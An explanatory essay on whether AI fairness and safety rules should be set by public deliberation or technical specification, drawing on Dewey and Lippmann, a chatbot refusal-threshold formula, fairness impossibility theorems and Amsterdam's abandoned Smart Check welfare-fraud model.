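# Should AI fairness and safety be settled by democratic deliberation or by technical specification?

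## What a technical specification is, and what makes a problem public

Developers build every AI system to some standard of fairness and safety, which the company or public agency behind the system usually sets within the limits of the law. Some philosophers, political theorists and computer scientists think the people who live with a system should set its standard, or share in setting it, through democratic deliberation, in which people exchange reasons before they decide. Others think specialists should set the standard, because it has no effect until somebody turns it into a technical specification, a precise statement of what the system must do or avoid, in a form that engineers can build and test.

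Suppose people ask a chatbot which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. Most want to avoid an accident, and a very few want to hurt somebody. The developer cannot tell them apart, so a program called a classifier estimates how likely each request is to come from someone who means harm, and the chatbot refuses if the estimate is above a certain cut-off. Where should the cut-off be, and who should choose it?

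Let p be the probability that the person means harm, H how bad it is to help someone who does, and R how bad it is to turn away someone who doesn't. The expected harm is p × H from answering and (1 − p) × R from refusing, so refusing is better when p > R / (R + H). A cut-off of 0.5 suits someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad. A cut-off of 0.1 suits someone who thinks helping a poisoner is nine times as bad as leaving a worried parent without an answer, and at 0.01 the ratio is ninety-nine to one. Engineers can check, at least roughly, whether the classifier's scores are accurate, and toxicologists can estimate how many injuries a given answer might lead to. Neither group can measure the ratio of H to R, but a developer who sets a cut-off is committed to some value for it, even if nobody there has thought about it.

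### From a rule to a working system

The cut-off is one part of a specification. A specification also has an objective, which is the quantity the system should maximize, such as the share of answers that users rate as helpful. It lists the inputs the system can use. The classifier might see only the question, or also the user's age and the rest of the conversation. It sets constraints that must hold even when breaking them would improve the objective, such as "never give instructions for making nerve agents" or "refuse at most one harmless request in a hundred". Its tests might be a few thousand requests that people have already sorted into harmful and harmless, with the error rates that count as a pass.

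People make choices in every part of this. Somebody sorted the test requests, and someone with a different view of harm would have sorted them differently. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) describe researchers as drawing a "bounding box" around the system they study, and warn that they may leave part of the relevant world outside it. For the chatbot, the box probably leaves out the warning on the bleach bottle, even though refusing to give those facts protects fewer people when anyone can read them in a shop.

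A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more of it. Developers shape its behaviour through further training rather than by typing in a rule about bleach, and rules enter that training in two main ways. In the first, paid raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, usually following the developer's guidelines. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score well with the second model. The working rule is then a pattern in many thousands of judgements, so nobody can read it as a written text. In the second, the developer writes a list of principles, which some companies call a constitution and others a model specification. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle and rewrites it, and an AI model replaces the raters in picking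 the answer that fits the principles better. Outsiders can read such a list and argue with it, but they cannot tell from the wording alone what the trained model will treat as "harmful". Developers can also combine the two methods and add a separate classifier.

People easily confuse the technical problem of how to make a system follow given rules with the normative problem of what the rules should be. A developer can solve either one and fail at the other. A chatbot might apply a foolish cut-off flawlessly, or have a sensible cut-off but misapply it because the classifier cannot recognize sarcasm. In practice, each problem also affects the other. If engineers report that the best available classifier will turn away a third of all nurses who ask about drug doses, people who chose a strict cut-off may want to reconsider.

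Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, count setting acceptable risk thresholds among the "hard normative questions", along with defining "fairness" and choosing the values an AI system should follow. They expect answers to differ with culture and context. They also note that people readily agree on some normative principles, such as avoiding human deaths. Other normative questions don't concern the public. For example, how blunt a chatbot should be with a user who has asked for bluntness is a question of value, but it is hard to see why anyone else should vote on it.

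### Dewey's public and Lippmann's doubt

The American philosopher John Dewey offered a test for when a matter concerns the public. In *The Public and Its Problems*, Dewey (1927) distinguished the consequences of an action for those who take part from its consequences for others. A conversation between two people is private if its effects stay between them, but not if they are merchants planning to corner a market. A public consists of everyone affected by the indirect consequences of other people's dealings to such an extent that those consequences need to be managed systematically. Dewey's example was the blood feud. An injury and its revenge were once the business of the two parties, until friends and relatives joined in and the quarrel ran on for generations. Once people recognised the wider damage, those who suffered from it had a common interest in stopping it, and they set up ways of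 settling such quarrels and appointed officials to handle them.

By this test, one person's exchange with a chatbot is usually private. The cut-off that governs all such exchanges is a better candidate for a public problem because it affects people who never used the chatbot, including a poisoner's possible victims. But Dewey said explicitly that calling a matter public does not make any particular public measure wise, and that laws can do more harm than the thing they were meant to control. Officials may manage the consequences on the public's behalf, and they may hire engineers to help.

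Dewey also thought that new technology creates publics faster than they can organise. Inventions change who affects whom, while political institutions stay the same, and the new public remains "inchoate". Its members often do not know they belong to it. They feel the consequences without tracing them to a source, as American farmers did when prices collapsed after the First World War. An applicant rejected by a bank's software may be in much the same position.

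Two years earlier, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1925) had argued in *The Phantom Public* that such a public could never do what democratic theory required of it. He pointed to the Chicago mayoral election of 1923, in which 723,000 of 1.4 million eligible people voted. About a quarter of the non-voters whom researchers interviewed said they had no interest at all. Lippmann did not blame them. He spent most of his time on public affairs, his main interest, and still could not form an opinion worth expressing on every question. He argued that more schooling would not help, because problems change faster than teachers can teach them.

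Lippmann's argument rests on whether people stand inside or outside a given problem, not on contempt for ordinary minds. An insider is in a position to understand the problem and act on it, but the same person is an outsider to nearly everything else, which is why able scientists and car manufacturers "often talk such nonsense about politics". Lippmann didn't credit insiders with moral knowledge either. He found no moral principle from which anyone could deduce what a bushel of wheat ought to buy. Even so, he held that the technical criteria and merits of a question are "not for the public". Outsiders are left to judge whether the insiders are following a settled rule or their own arbitrary desires, and to support one side or the other.

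Dewey granted much of this. One of his cases was Muscle Shoals, where the United States government had funded a nitrogen plant during the war and then could not decide what to do with it. The decision involved chemistry, farming, industry and finance. Few voters could have weighed it, and the legislators were paralysed too. Dewey even stated the specialists' case at full strength: sanitation, housing, transport and taxation are "technical matters, as much so as the construction of an efficient engine", so voting has nothing to contribute. He replied that this is true of administration, but opposing social forces have to reach some settlement before technical work can start. A chemist can work out what nitrogen from the plant would cost, but not how much of it should go to farmers and how much to the army.

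*The Problem of Method*, the last chapter of Dewey's book, argues that experts who become a class of their own lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve. In Dewey's example, the person who wears the shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He concludes that experts should find out the facts and publish them, and that the public needs only to be able to judge how those facts bear on its common concerns.

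Lippmann and Dewey disagree less about the chatbot than people usually suppose, since neither would have the public design the classifier. Lippmann's public could ask whether the company has a stated cut-off, keeps to it, and changes it by a regular procedure. Companies with cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9 could both pass this test. Dewey's public would learn from the experts how many people each cut-off turns away and how many injuries it might prevent, and would then say which cut-off it preferred.

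Whether people can do this well is a factual question that Dewey left open. He wrote that no one can tell how good people's judgement might be while secrecy and propaganda keep the facts from them. His shoe comparison is also limited, because people know when a chatbot has refused them, but a rejected loan applicant may not know that an automated system was involved. Lippmann's doubt persists in philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a large body of opinion holds that most classical theories of democracy require more of citizens than anyone can reasonably expect.

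### What deliberation adds to a vote

Dewey admitted that majority rule by itself is as foolish as its critics say, but argued that it never occurs by itself. Debate, persuasion and changes of view to meet a minority's objections come before the vote, and *The Problem of Method* cites the politician Samuel Tilden's remark that how a majority comes to be one is the more important thing. Later theorists built a theory of democracy around this earlier stage. Tufts University's *Deliberative democracy* defines a deliberative democracy as one in which people discuss before they make decisions and have reasonably equal power over the result. Theorists dispute exactly which conditions the discussion has to meet, but the list typically includes fair participation, freedom from coercion and censorship, and contact between people who disagree. Some add civility, and others object to it.

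Smith (2010), in *Deliberative democracy*, contrasts the theory with voting that merely adds up preferences and with bargaining in which each side pursues its own interest. A poll on the chatbot would record that, say, 60 per cent of people want it stricter. In a deliberation, someone in that majority might hear from a cleaner who mixes chemicals every day and needs a quick answer, and might then ask for a rule the poll did not offer, such as a warning without the recipe.

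The theory also requires those in power to give reasons to the people their decisions bind. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* applies this even to the hard case of going to war. Before the invasion of Iraq, President George W. Bush and his advisers recognised that they had to justify themselves to the American people and to other countries. The example also shows a limit of this requirement, because leaders can give people reasons without letting them decide. Whether a decision made without such reasons lacks legitimacy, meaning a rightful claim on those who disagree with it, is a separate question.

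A whole country cannot deliberate together, so organisers often convene a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to mirror the population. The assembly hears from experts and then makes recommendations. Seger and colleagues note that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had run national and transnational pilots of this kind by 2023, and then a nearly global one.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

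Technology companies often promise to "democratise" AI, and usually they mean something else. Seger and colleagues sort the promises into four kinds:

| What spreads | Example |
|---|---|
| Use | Stability AI offering its image generator to "billions of people" |
| Development | More than 1,000 volunteers building BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages |
| Profits | A proposed "Windfall Clause", under which firms would give away part of any profits above, say, 1 per cent of world output |
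| Governance | Affected people sharing in decisions about how anyone uses, develops or releases AI |

The first two concern access to the technology, and the third concerns access to the money it earns. Only the fourth concerns who sets the rules, and it can conflict with the others. A public that had control over AI might well vote to restrict access to some of it. Drug-discovery software is a likely case, because few people besides pharmaceutical researchers benefit from using it directly, and it can also find new poisons.

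Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues also argue, in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, that wide access to a technology does not make it democratic. Their example is the Gilbert U-238 Atomic Energy Lab, a toy containing real uranium that American parents could buy for their children in the 1950s. It gave people wide access to uranium, and hardly anyone today regrets the rules that ended that access. They define democracy as a fair and equal procedure for making collective decisions, which handing out tools does not provide. Companies that promise AI "for social good" do not provide one either, because somebody still has to decide what counts as good.

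Seger and colleagues go further and give governance priority over the other three, because they argue that wide use or development is desirable only if the people it affects want it. Someone who thinks that specialists judge some risks better than the public does would reject this argument, while still agreeing that the four meanings differ.

### Where the dispute came from

Within computing, the argument grew out of two research communities and a body of criticism. AI safety research began with the fear that very capable systems might escape their designers' control, with human extinction as the worst case. People find it hard to spell out the norms behind their own goals, so the field's central technical idea, as Andrus and colleagues describe it, is to align systems with the rewards people intend rather than those they manage to specify. In 2021 they judged that the field's interest in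 society still did not extend beyond catastrophes.

The criticism came from science and technology studies, which examines how societies and technologies shape each other. Scholars in the field had long argued that technical designs carry political values. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) apply this argument to definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that rivals human intelligence. They argue that OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by performance at "economically valuable work", ranks other kinds of work lower. They object to people presenting such choices as technical when others could reasonably choose differently, but they do not call the choices themselves mistakes.

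Andrus and colleagues draw on the same discipline to list traps that engineers fall into. One is applying a solution from one setting to another where it does not fit, such as treating bank loans and pretrial detention as the same fairness problem. Another is expecting a technical fix to settle a political dispute. Law does not always prevent this, since the European Union's data protection regulation left some requirements, such as consent, so vague that large companies could set their own standards before the law caught up.

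Research on fair machine learning has taken up this criticism most readily. The field grew out of work on biased data in the 2000s, and became more urgent when the news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in software that American courts used when deciding whether to detain people before trial. Researchers in the field turned fairness into mathematical criteria that a program can meet or fail. They also found that some of these criteria cannot be met together, so a developer who adopts one may have to give up another.

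## Finding the value choices in a fairness measure

Amsterdam's welfare department had to choose between criteria of this kind when it built Smart Check, a computer model that picked welfare applications for investigation. The city began designing it in 2019, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations. Also in 2019, the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over it in 2021.

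To avoid a repeat, Amsterdam tested its model for bias, hired the consulting firm Deloitte and asked welfare recipients for advice. The city gave journalists the code when they requested it, and later ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. Outsiders can therefore follow Amsterdam's choice of a fairness measure much more closely than usual.

Every welfare application in the city goes to a caseworker, who passes doubtful ones to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant or turn up at the door, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half the time they find nothing wrong. Smart Check was supposed to take over the first screening and send investigators fewer applicants, with more real errors among them. It calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and the number of addresses on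 file, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city's public description of the system, lists three steps after a flag: one employee checks whether the flag makes sense, another investigates, and someone else decides on the benefit.

### One model, four measures

The journalists at Lighthouse Reports, in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, give these figures for the city's original model:

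| Measure | Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Of all applicants, how many does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | Of applicants who did nothing wrong, how many does it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Of applicants it flags, how many did nothing wrong? | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Of all applicants, how many does it flag wrongly? | 13.70% | 17.68% |

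Dutch applicants do better on every measure except the false discovery rate, where non-Dutch applicants do better. The size of the gap also varies among the measures that favour Dutch applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged as a share of all applicants, and about 70 per cent more likely as a share of applicants who did nothing wrong, meaning they neither committed fraud nor made honest mistakes on the form.

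Different people have reason to care about different rows. Someone who filled in the form honestly and wants to know her chance of a home visit should look at the false positive rate. An investigator reviewing a flagged file needs the false discovery rate. If flags on Dutch applicants are wrong more often, the investigator has reason to give those applicants more benefit of the doubt. People who object to the city putting one group under more suspicion than another, whatever its investigations find, will care most about the share flagged.

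### Why the measures disagree

Of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flagged 346, 209 rightly and 137 wrongly. Those 137 were 25.86 per cent of the applicants who had done nothing wrong, so that group numbered about 530, and the other 470 had applications that deserved a check. The base rate, meaning the share of a group that has what the system is looking for, was therefore about 47 per cent. For every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the same arithmetic gives 354 rightful flags, 177 wrongful ones and a base rate of about 60 per cent.

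This difference in base rates ties the measures together. Let p be a group's base rate, FDR its false discovery rate, and TPR its true positive rate, the share of true cases that the model catches. In a group of N people there are p × N true cases, and the model catches TPR × p × N of them. For every rightful flag there are FDR / (1 − FDR) wrongful ones, which gives the number of people it flags wrongly. Dividing that by the (1 − p) × N people who did nothing wrong gives:

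false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR) × TPR

Now suppose the city had built a model with a false discovery rate of 35 per cent and a true positive rate of 50 per cent for both groups. Among 1,000 Dutch applicants, it would correctly flag 235 and wrongly flag 127 of the 530 who had done nothing wrong, a false positive rate of about 24 per cent. Among 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it would correctly flag about 299 and wrongly flag 161 of the 403 who had done nothing wrong, a false positive rate of about 40 per cent. This could happen without anyone treating non-Dutch applicants more harshly. Their group has more true cases, so the model would make more correct flags. Because the ratio of wrong to correct flags is fixed, it would also make more wrong ones, among fewer honest applicants.

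The source of the base rates therefore matters. Rates of 47 and 60 per cent are much too high for ordinary applications, of which caseworkers used to flag about 7 per cent. But the city had trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, and officials had labelled more than half of them "investigation worthy". The rates therefore probably describe people already under suspicion. The city also admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation.

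The gap between the groups may be partly a product of the old procedure. The city's own tests suggested that caseworkers were less likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. If they referred non-Dutch applicants only on stronger evidence, past investigations of that group would contain a higher share of true cases even if the two groups made errors equally often. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people as responding to the system that classifies them, so that a base rate also depends partly on the rewards and penalties attached to a flag. The formula holds for any value of p, but someone has to decide whose records to treat as accurate when estimating it.

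### What the impossibility theorems prove

Researchers worked this out after a dispute over COMPAS, software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. The program's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both were right. In the data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates in the formula and the other two terms equal for both groups, the false positive rate is about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

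Chouldechova's theorem concerns a yes-or-no rating at a given cut-off. If two groups have different base rates and the same false discovery rate, they cannot also have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate (the share of true cases that the model misses). This follows from the formula because the base rate, p, is then the only term on the right-hand side that differs between the groups. The exception is a false discovery rate of zero, which means that nobody is wrongly flagged.

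Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for the scores themselves. They set out three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 0.3, 30 per cent are true cases, and so on for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: people who are not true cases get the same average score in both groups.
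- Balance for the positive class: people who are true cases get the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that a method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. To see why, let x be a group's average score among people who are not true cases, and y its average score among people who are. The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate p, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to p × (1 − y) = (1 − p) × x. If x is 0 and y is 1, the method predicts perfectly. Otherwise p / (1 − p) must equal x / (1 − y), which is the same number for both groups, so their base rates are equal.

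*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) deals with another conflict, between flagging equal shares of each group and making errors at equal rates. If a model caught half the true cases in each Amsterdam group and wrongly flagged a quarter of everyone else, it would flag about 37 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of non-Dutch ones, because the non-Dutch group has a larger share of true cases.

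The theorems rule out meeting certain criteria exactly and all at once, but they do not imply that every gain on one measure worsens another. Lighthouse Reports overstates them when it describes a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing bias by one definition will "always" increase it by another. Suppose the city had kept its original model but cancelled one flag in four, at random, for non-Dutch applicants only. Their false positive rate would have fallen from 44 to 33 per cent, closer to the Dutch 26, and the share flagged from 53 to 40 per cent, closer to the Dutch 35. The share of true cases caught would have fallen from 59 per cent to almost exactly the Dutch 44. The false discovery rate would not have changed, because random cancellation removes correct and incorrect flags in the same proportion. However, the city would have missed about 88 more true cases per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants,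 and it would have had to treat people differently because of their nationality.

Kleinberg and colleagues extended their theorem to approximate fairness. If a method comes close to meeting all three conditions, the data must come close to one of the two exceptions. But a wide range of practical cases can count as "close". In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed each measure to differ between groups by a set tolerance and counted the combinations of error rates that were still possible. They found 3,640 with no tolerance, all where the base rates were equal, and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten percentage points. With a tolerance of five points, there were still many, provided the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

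In Amsterdam, the base rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differed by about 13 percentage points. A hypothetical model with false discovery rates of 35 per cent for Dutch applicants and 30 per cent for non-Dutch applicants, and true positive rates of 50 and 45 per cent, would have false positive rates of about 24 and 29 per cent. All three gaps are within five points. Such a model would have to be somewhat more accurate than the one the city had, and somebody would still have to decide whether five points is close enough, given that honest non-Dutch applicants would be more likely to get a needless visit.

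Bell and colleagues also looked for fair selections in five real datasets. In results from a Ukrainian mathematics exam, where the base rates of rural and urban pupils differed by 12 points, they could select anywhere from 5 to 90 per cent of the pupils and stay within the limits on all three measures. For the German exam, where the gap was 18 points, they found no fair selection of any size. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because their program already had the outcomes when it picked the pupils, whereas a city has to flag applicants before it knows who made an error. The experiment shows that fair selections exist, but leaves open whether anyone can train a model to find them. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) also concludes that approximate fairness is possible, but that keeping the same predictive power requires giving up more fairness as the gap in base rates grows.

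### The measure Amsterdam chose

City officials chose the false positive share because they saw investigating someone without cause as the serious harm and wanted each group to bear an equal part of it. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it mostly measured how efficiently the model predicted and reflected too little of the effect on vulnerable groups.

That is a defensible moral position, but it contains further choices that are easy to miss. The officials divided the number of people wrongly flagged by everyone in the group rather than by those who did nothing wrong. Even if they had succeeded completely, and the model had wrongly flagged 15 per cent of each group, honest non-Dutch applicants would have been flagged more often than honest Dutch ones. With base rates of 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants, an honest Dutch applicant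 would have had a 28 per cent chance of a flag and an honest non-Dutch applicant a 37 per cent chance.

The measure also leaves out the errors the model misses. The city argued for Smart Check partly because people who receive money they are not entitled to may have to pay it back, and can end up in debt. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Someone who took that harm as seriously as a needless investigation would also have wanted the two groups to have similar shares of missed errors. Someone who thinks fairness means whatever has the best consequences overall might not have asked for equality between groups.

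In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the original model and found it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team knew these results would end the project, so they reweighted the training data. They gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one among past cases that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. This made nationality less closely correlated with having made an error, so a model trained on the reweighted data was less likely to rely on characteristics that are more common among migrants.

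It worked by the city's measure, since Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates had grown substantially. The theorems did not force this result, but it is unsurprising when a model becomes less likely to flag one group, because the remaining flags tend to be the ones most likely to be correct.

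Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighting increased the difference. The city later explained that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. It had chosen which groups to compare as well as how to compare them, and it tried to correct the model only for nationality. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned officials in a letter that a model could be fair to migrants in general and still unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postal codes. *The Pokémon Theorem* contains a mathematical version of this worry, in which a model can satisfy every criterion on a finite checklist while the groups still differ in some way that none of the criteria covers.

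### The council that said stop

Before any of these tests, the city asked its Participation Council for advice. The council is a body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff explained the model's purpose, data and bias analysis to the council in late 2021, and two more meetings followed. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the journalists, "Everyone was against it."

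In March 2022 the council formally advised the city to stop. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, lists three concerns. The council considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of possible fraud. It thought the city was using far too much personal data to catch a small number of irregular applications, and its letter put fraudulent applications at only about 3 per cent. It also objected to the city running algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. None of these objections depends on the difference between a false positive share and a false discovery rate. The council opposed building the screening system at all, while the city was working on how to make it fair.

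The city treated the advice as a list of things to fix. It dropped age and some other characteristics, took more care with personal data, and then carried on. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. He may have been right, but the group's feelings don't affect whether checking every applicant's data is proportionate when so few applications are fraudulent. City staff write on openresearch.amsterdam that citizen participation "played a crucial role" in developing the model. The council did change the model's inputs, but the city did not follow the council's main recommendation at the time.

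The elected city council did not choose the measure either. Its members learned of the project in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, told the journalists that the council was clearly "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

### The pilot and the decision to end it

The city and Lighthouse Reports disagree about the pilot, including its dates. City staff date it from April to August 2023 on openresearch.amsterdam and from April to July in the Algorithm Register, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. The model screened nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time its flags affected the applicants.

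According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found that the model "appeared to perform better" than the old method and made fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations, which were barely more likely than before to turn up a real problem. More investigations with nearly the same hit rate would mean more false positives, so the two accounts cannot both be right about the same applications, though the dates suggest they may cover different ones. It is also unclear what either side could compare the model with. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which would leave no human decisions from the same months for comparison, but the joint investigation describes a human reviewing the same applications at the launch.

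The journalists found that the pattern of bias had reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Nobody has fully explained this. Lighthouse Reports offers a simpler explanation for the number of flags, which is that the cut-off was too low because the model had learned from data in which more than half the cases deserved investigation.

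A rough calculation shows how much that could matter. If the score is read as a probability, a cut-off of 0.56 suits someone who thinks a needless investigation is slightly worse than a missed error, by the same reasoning as for the chatbot's cut-off. But suppose half the training cases deserved investigation and only 7 per cent of ordinary applications do. If nothing else changes, a score of 0.56 then corresponds to a real probability of about 9 per cent. Flagging people at that level makes sense only if a missed error is about ten times as bad as a needless investigation, yet the city had set out to spare people needless investigations. Engineers could have corrected the cut-off, but only after someone told them which ratio the city wanted.

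In early November 2023, de Zwart recommended that the city end the project. He argued that it unavoidably risked automating unequal treatment, and that nobody had shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months of testing. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end to the fall of 2024, but its longer account and the city's both give November 2023.) The city council agreed on 17 April, evidently in 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

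When the city stopped using the model, applications went back to caseworkers, whom the city's own tests had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. This was a decision to keep a process with biases of its own, though Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called it "a bit like no decision". Kleinberg and colleagues say their theorem applies equally to human decision-makers. Van der Vliet agreed that the old system discriminated, and said the council had always said so. She and other advocates thought the real problems were that benefits lagged behind the cost of living and that the city distrusted claimants.

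### Who could have chosen

Amsterdam could not have chosen its fairness measure by mathematics alone. The theorems show which combinations are impossible, and given base rates and a tolerance, an engineer can calculate which are left. But the false positive share, the false positive rate and the false discovery rate all correctly describe the same model, and no calculation can show which inequality is worst. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* attributes the difficulty to statistical criteria being context-free, so that they give little guidance on which trade-off is acceptable. Even after a criterion is fixed, there are still choices about how to meet it. The researcher Hilde Weerts, in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, points out that there are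 "a billion ways" to select equal numbers of men and women, and that many may have nothing to do with the reason for wanting equal numbers.

People can also reject all the fairness measures. Van Trigt's Dutch article *Amnesty International* (2026) reports that Amnesty wants to ban governments from using risk-profiling algorithms, and wants public bodies to stop using them before any ban takes effect. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Comparing error rates cannot settle whether the city should do that instead.

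None of this proves that the public must choose. Concluding that the people affected should make a value choice requires a premise about who has the right or the ability to make such choices, and the theorems don't supply one. In Amsterdam, officials chose the measure, an alderman answerable to an elected council ended the project, and a panel of welfare recipients had advised against it from the start. A court applying discrimination law might also have had a claim to decide. Someone could accept the proofs in full and still think that any of these was the right body to decide.

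## Finding the value choices in a safety requirement

Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to help a poisoner, which makes safety look easier to agree on than fairness, but a developer still has to decide how many harmless people the chatbot may turn away for each poisoner it stops. If the harm of helping a poisoner (H) is 99 times the harm of a wrongful refusal (R), the formula puts the chatbot's cut-off at 1 per cent. If H is 9 times R, the cut-off is 10 per cent.

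Suppose 1,000 requests come in, each with a 5 per cent chance of being harmful. A developer with the 1 per cent cut-off refuses all of them, including about 950 harmless ones. A developer with the 10 per cent cut-off answers all of them, including about 50 harmful ones. Neither has miscalculated, but the first treats one harmful answer as being as bad as 99 wrongful refusals, and the second treats it as being as bad as 9. Answering everything is therefore as bad as 4,950 wrongful refusals by the first developer's ratio and 450 by the second's, compared with the 950 that result from refusing everything. The two policies would be equally bad at a ratio of 19 to 1.

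Measuring the risk more accurately might not help. If engineers found that the true risk was 2 per cent, or 8 per cent, both developers would carry on as before. A classifier that was better at telling people apart could help a great deal. If it sorted the same 1,000 requests into 900 with a 0.5 per cent risk and 100 with a 45.5 per cent risk, both developers would answer the 900 and refuse the 100. They would no longer disagree, although the chatbot would still answer four or five harmful requests and refuse about 55 harmless ones. Engineers can therefore sometimes make the ratio of H to R matter less.

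Some people would reject the formula itself. It treats fifty poisonings as fifty times as bad as one, and it gives every wrongful refusal the same weight, whether the person asking is a cleaner in a room full of fumes or a mildly curious student. Someone who believes that a company must never help a poisoner, however many wrongful refusals that causes, could not supply the ratio the formula requires.

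### Rudner's argument about evidence

The philosopher Richard Rudner made this point more generally in 1953, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people would want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

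The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 per cent has accepted that this figure is right, and that the evidence for it can also be strong or weak. Jeffrey denied that holding a degree of belief amounts to accepting anything.

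For the chatbot, Jeffrey's division of labour works fairly well. Engineers report the 5 per cent and somebody else picks the cut-off. Rudner was right that the 5 per cent itself involves judgement, because someone decided which test requests to call harmful and how many were enough. But that judgement matters mainly when the estimate is close to the cut-off. The 5 per cent estimate could be off by several points without changing what either developer does.

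People can easily mistake a dispute over a cut-off for one about accuracy. For example, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) describes a test of Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service, by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU compared photographs of members of Congress with public arrest photographs and reported false matches, 40 per cent of them involving people of colour. It concluded that the police should not use the service. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommended for such a high-risk task.

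Both could be right, since a lower threshold produces more false matches. Amazon had already judged how bad it is to match an innocent person to a criminal record when it recommended a higher threshold for high-risk tasks. But this was only a recommendation, so customers could judge differently, and the people in the photographs had no part in choosing either threshold.

### What makes "safe" a vague word

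In a longer paper with the same title, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) trace disputes about safety to vagueness, which philosophers usually illustrate with a heap of sand. If you remove one grain at a time, the heap eventually disappears, but nobody can say which grain made the difference. "Harmful request" is vague in the same way. Many small steps separate a harmless question about which cleaning products not to mix from a harmful one about how to gas a neighbour. The paper sets out three accounts of vagueness and links each to a kind of feedback that developers can collect.

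According to epistemicism, there is an exact boundary, but people don't know where it is. More information would help, so Dobbe and colleagues connect this account with preference learning, in which a machine works out what people want from what they do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that start out uncertain about human preferences and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. Dobbe and colleagues object that the relevant behaviour may be rare, or that watching people closely enough to learn from it may be wrong. A further problem for the chatbot's developer is that a poisoner's victims leave no trace in the chat logs.

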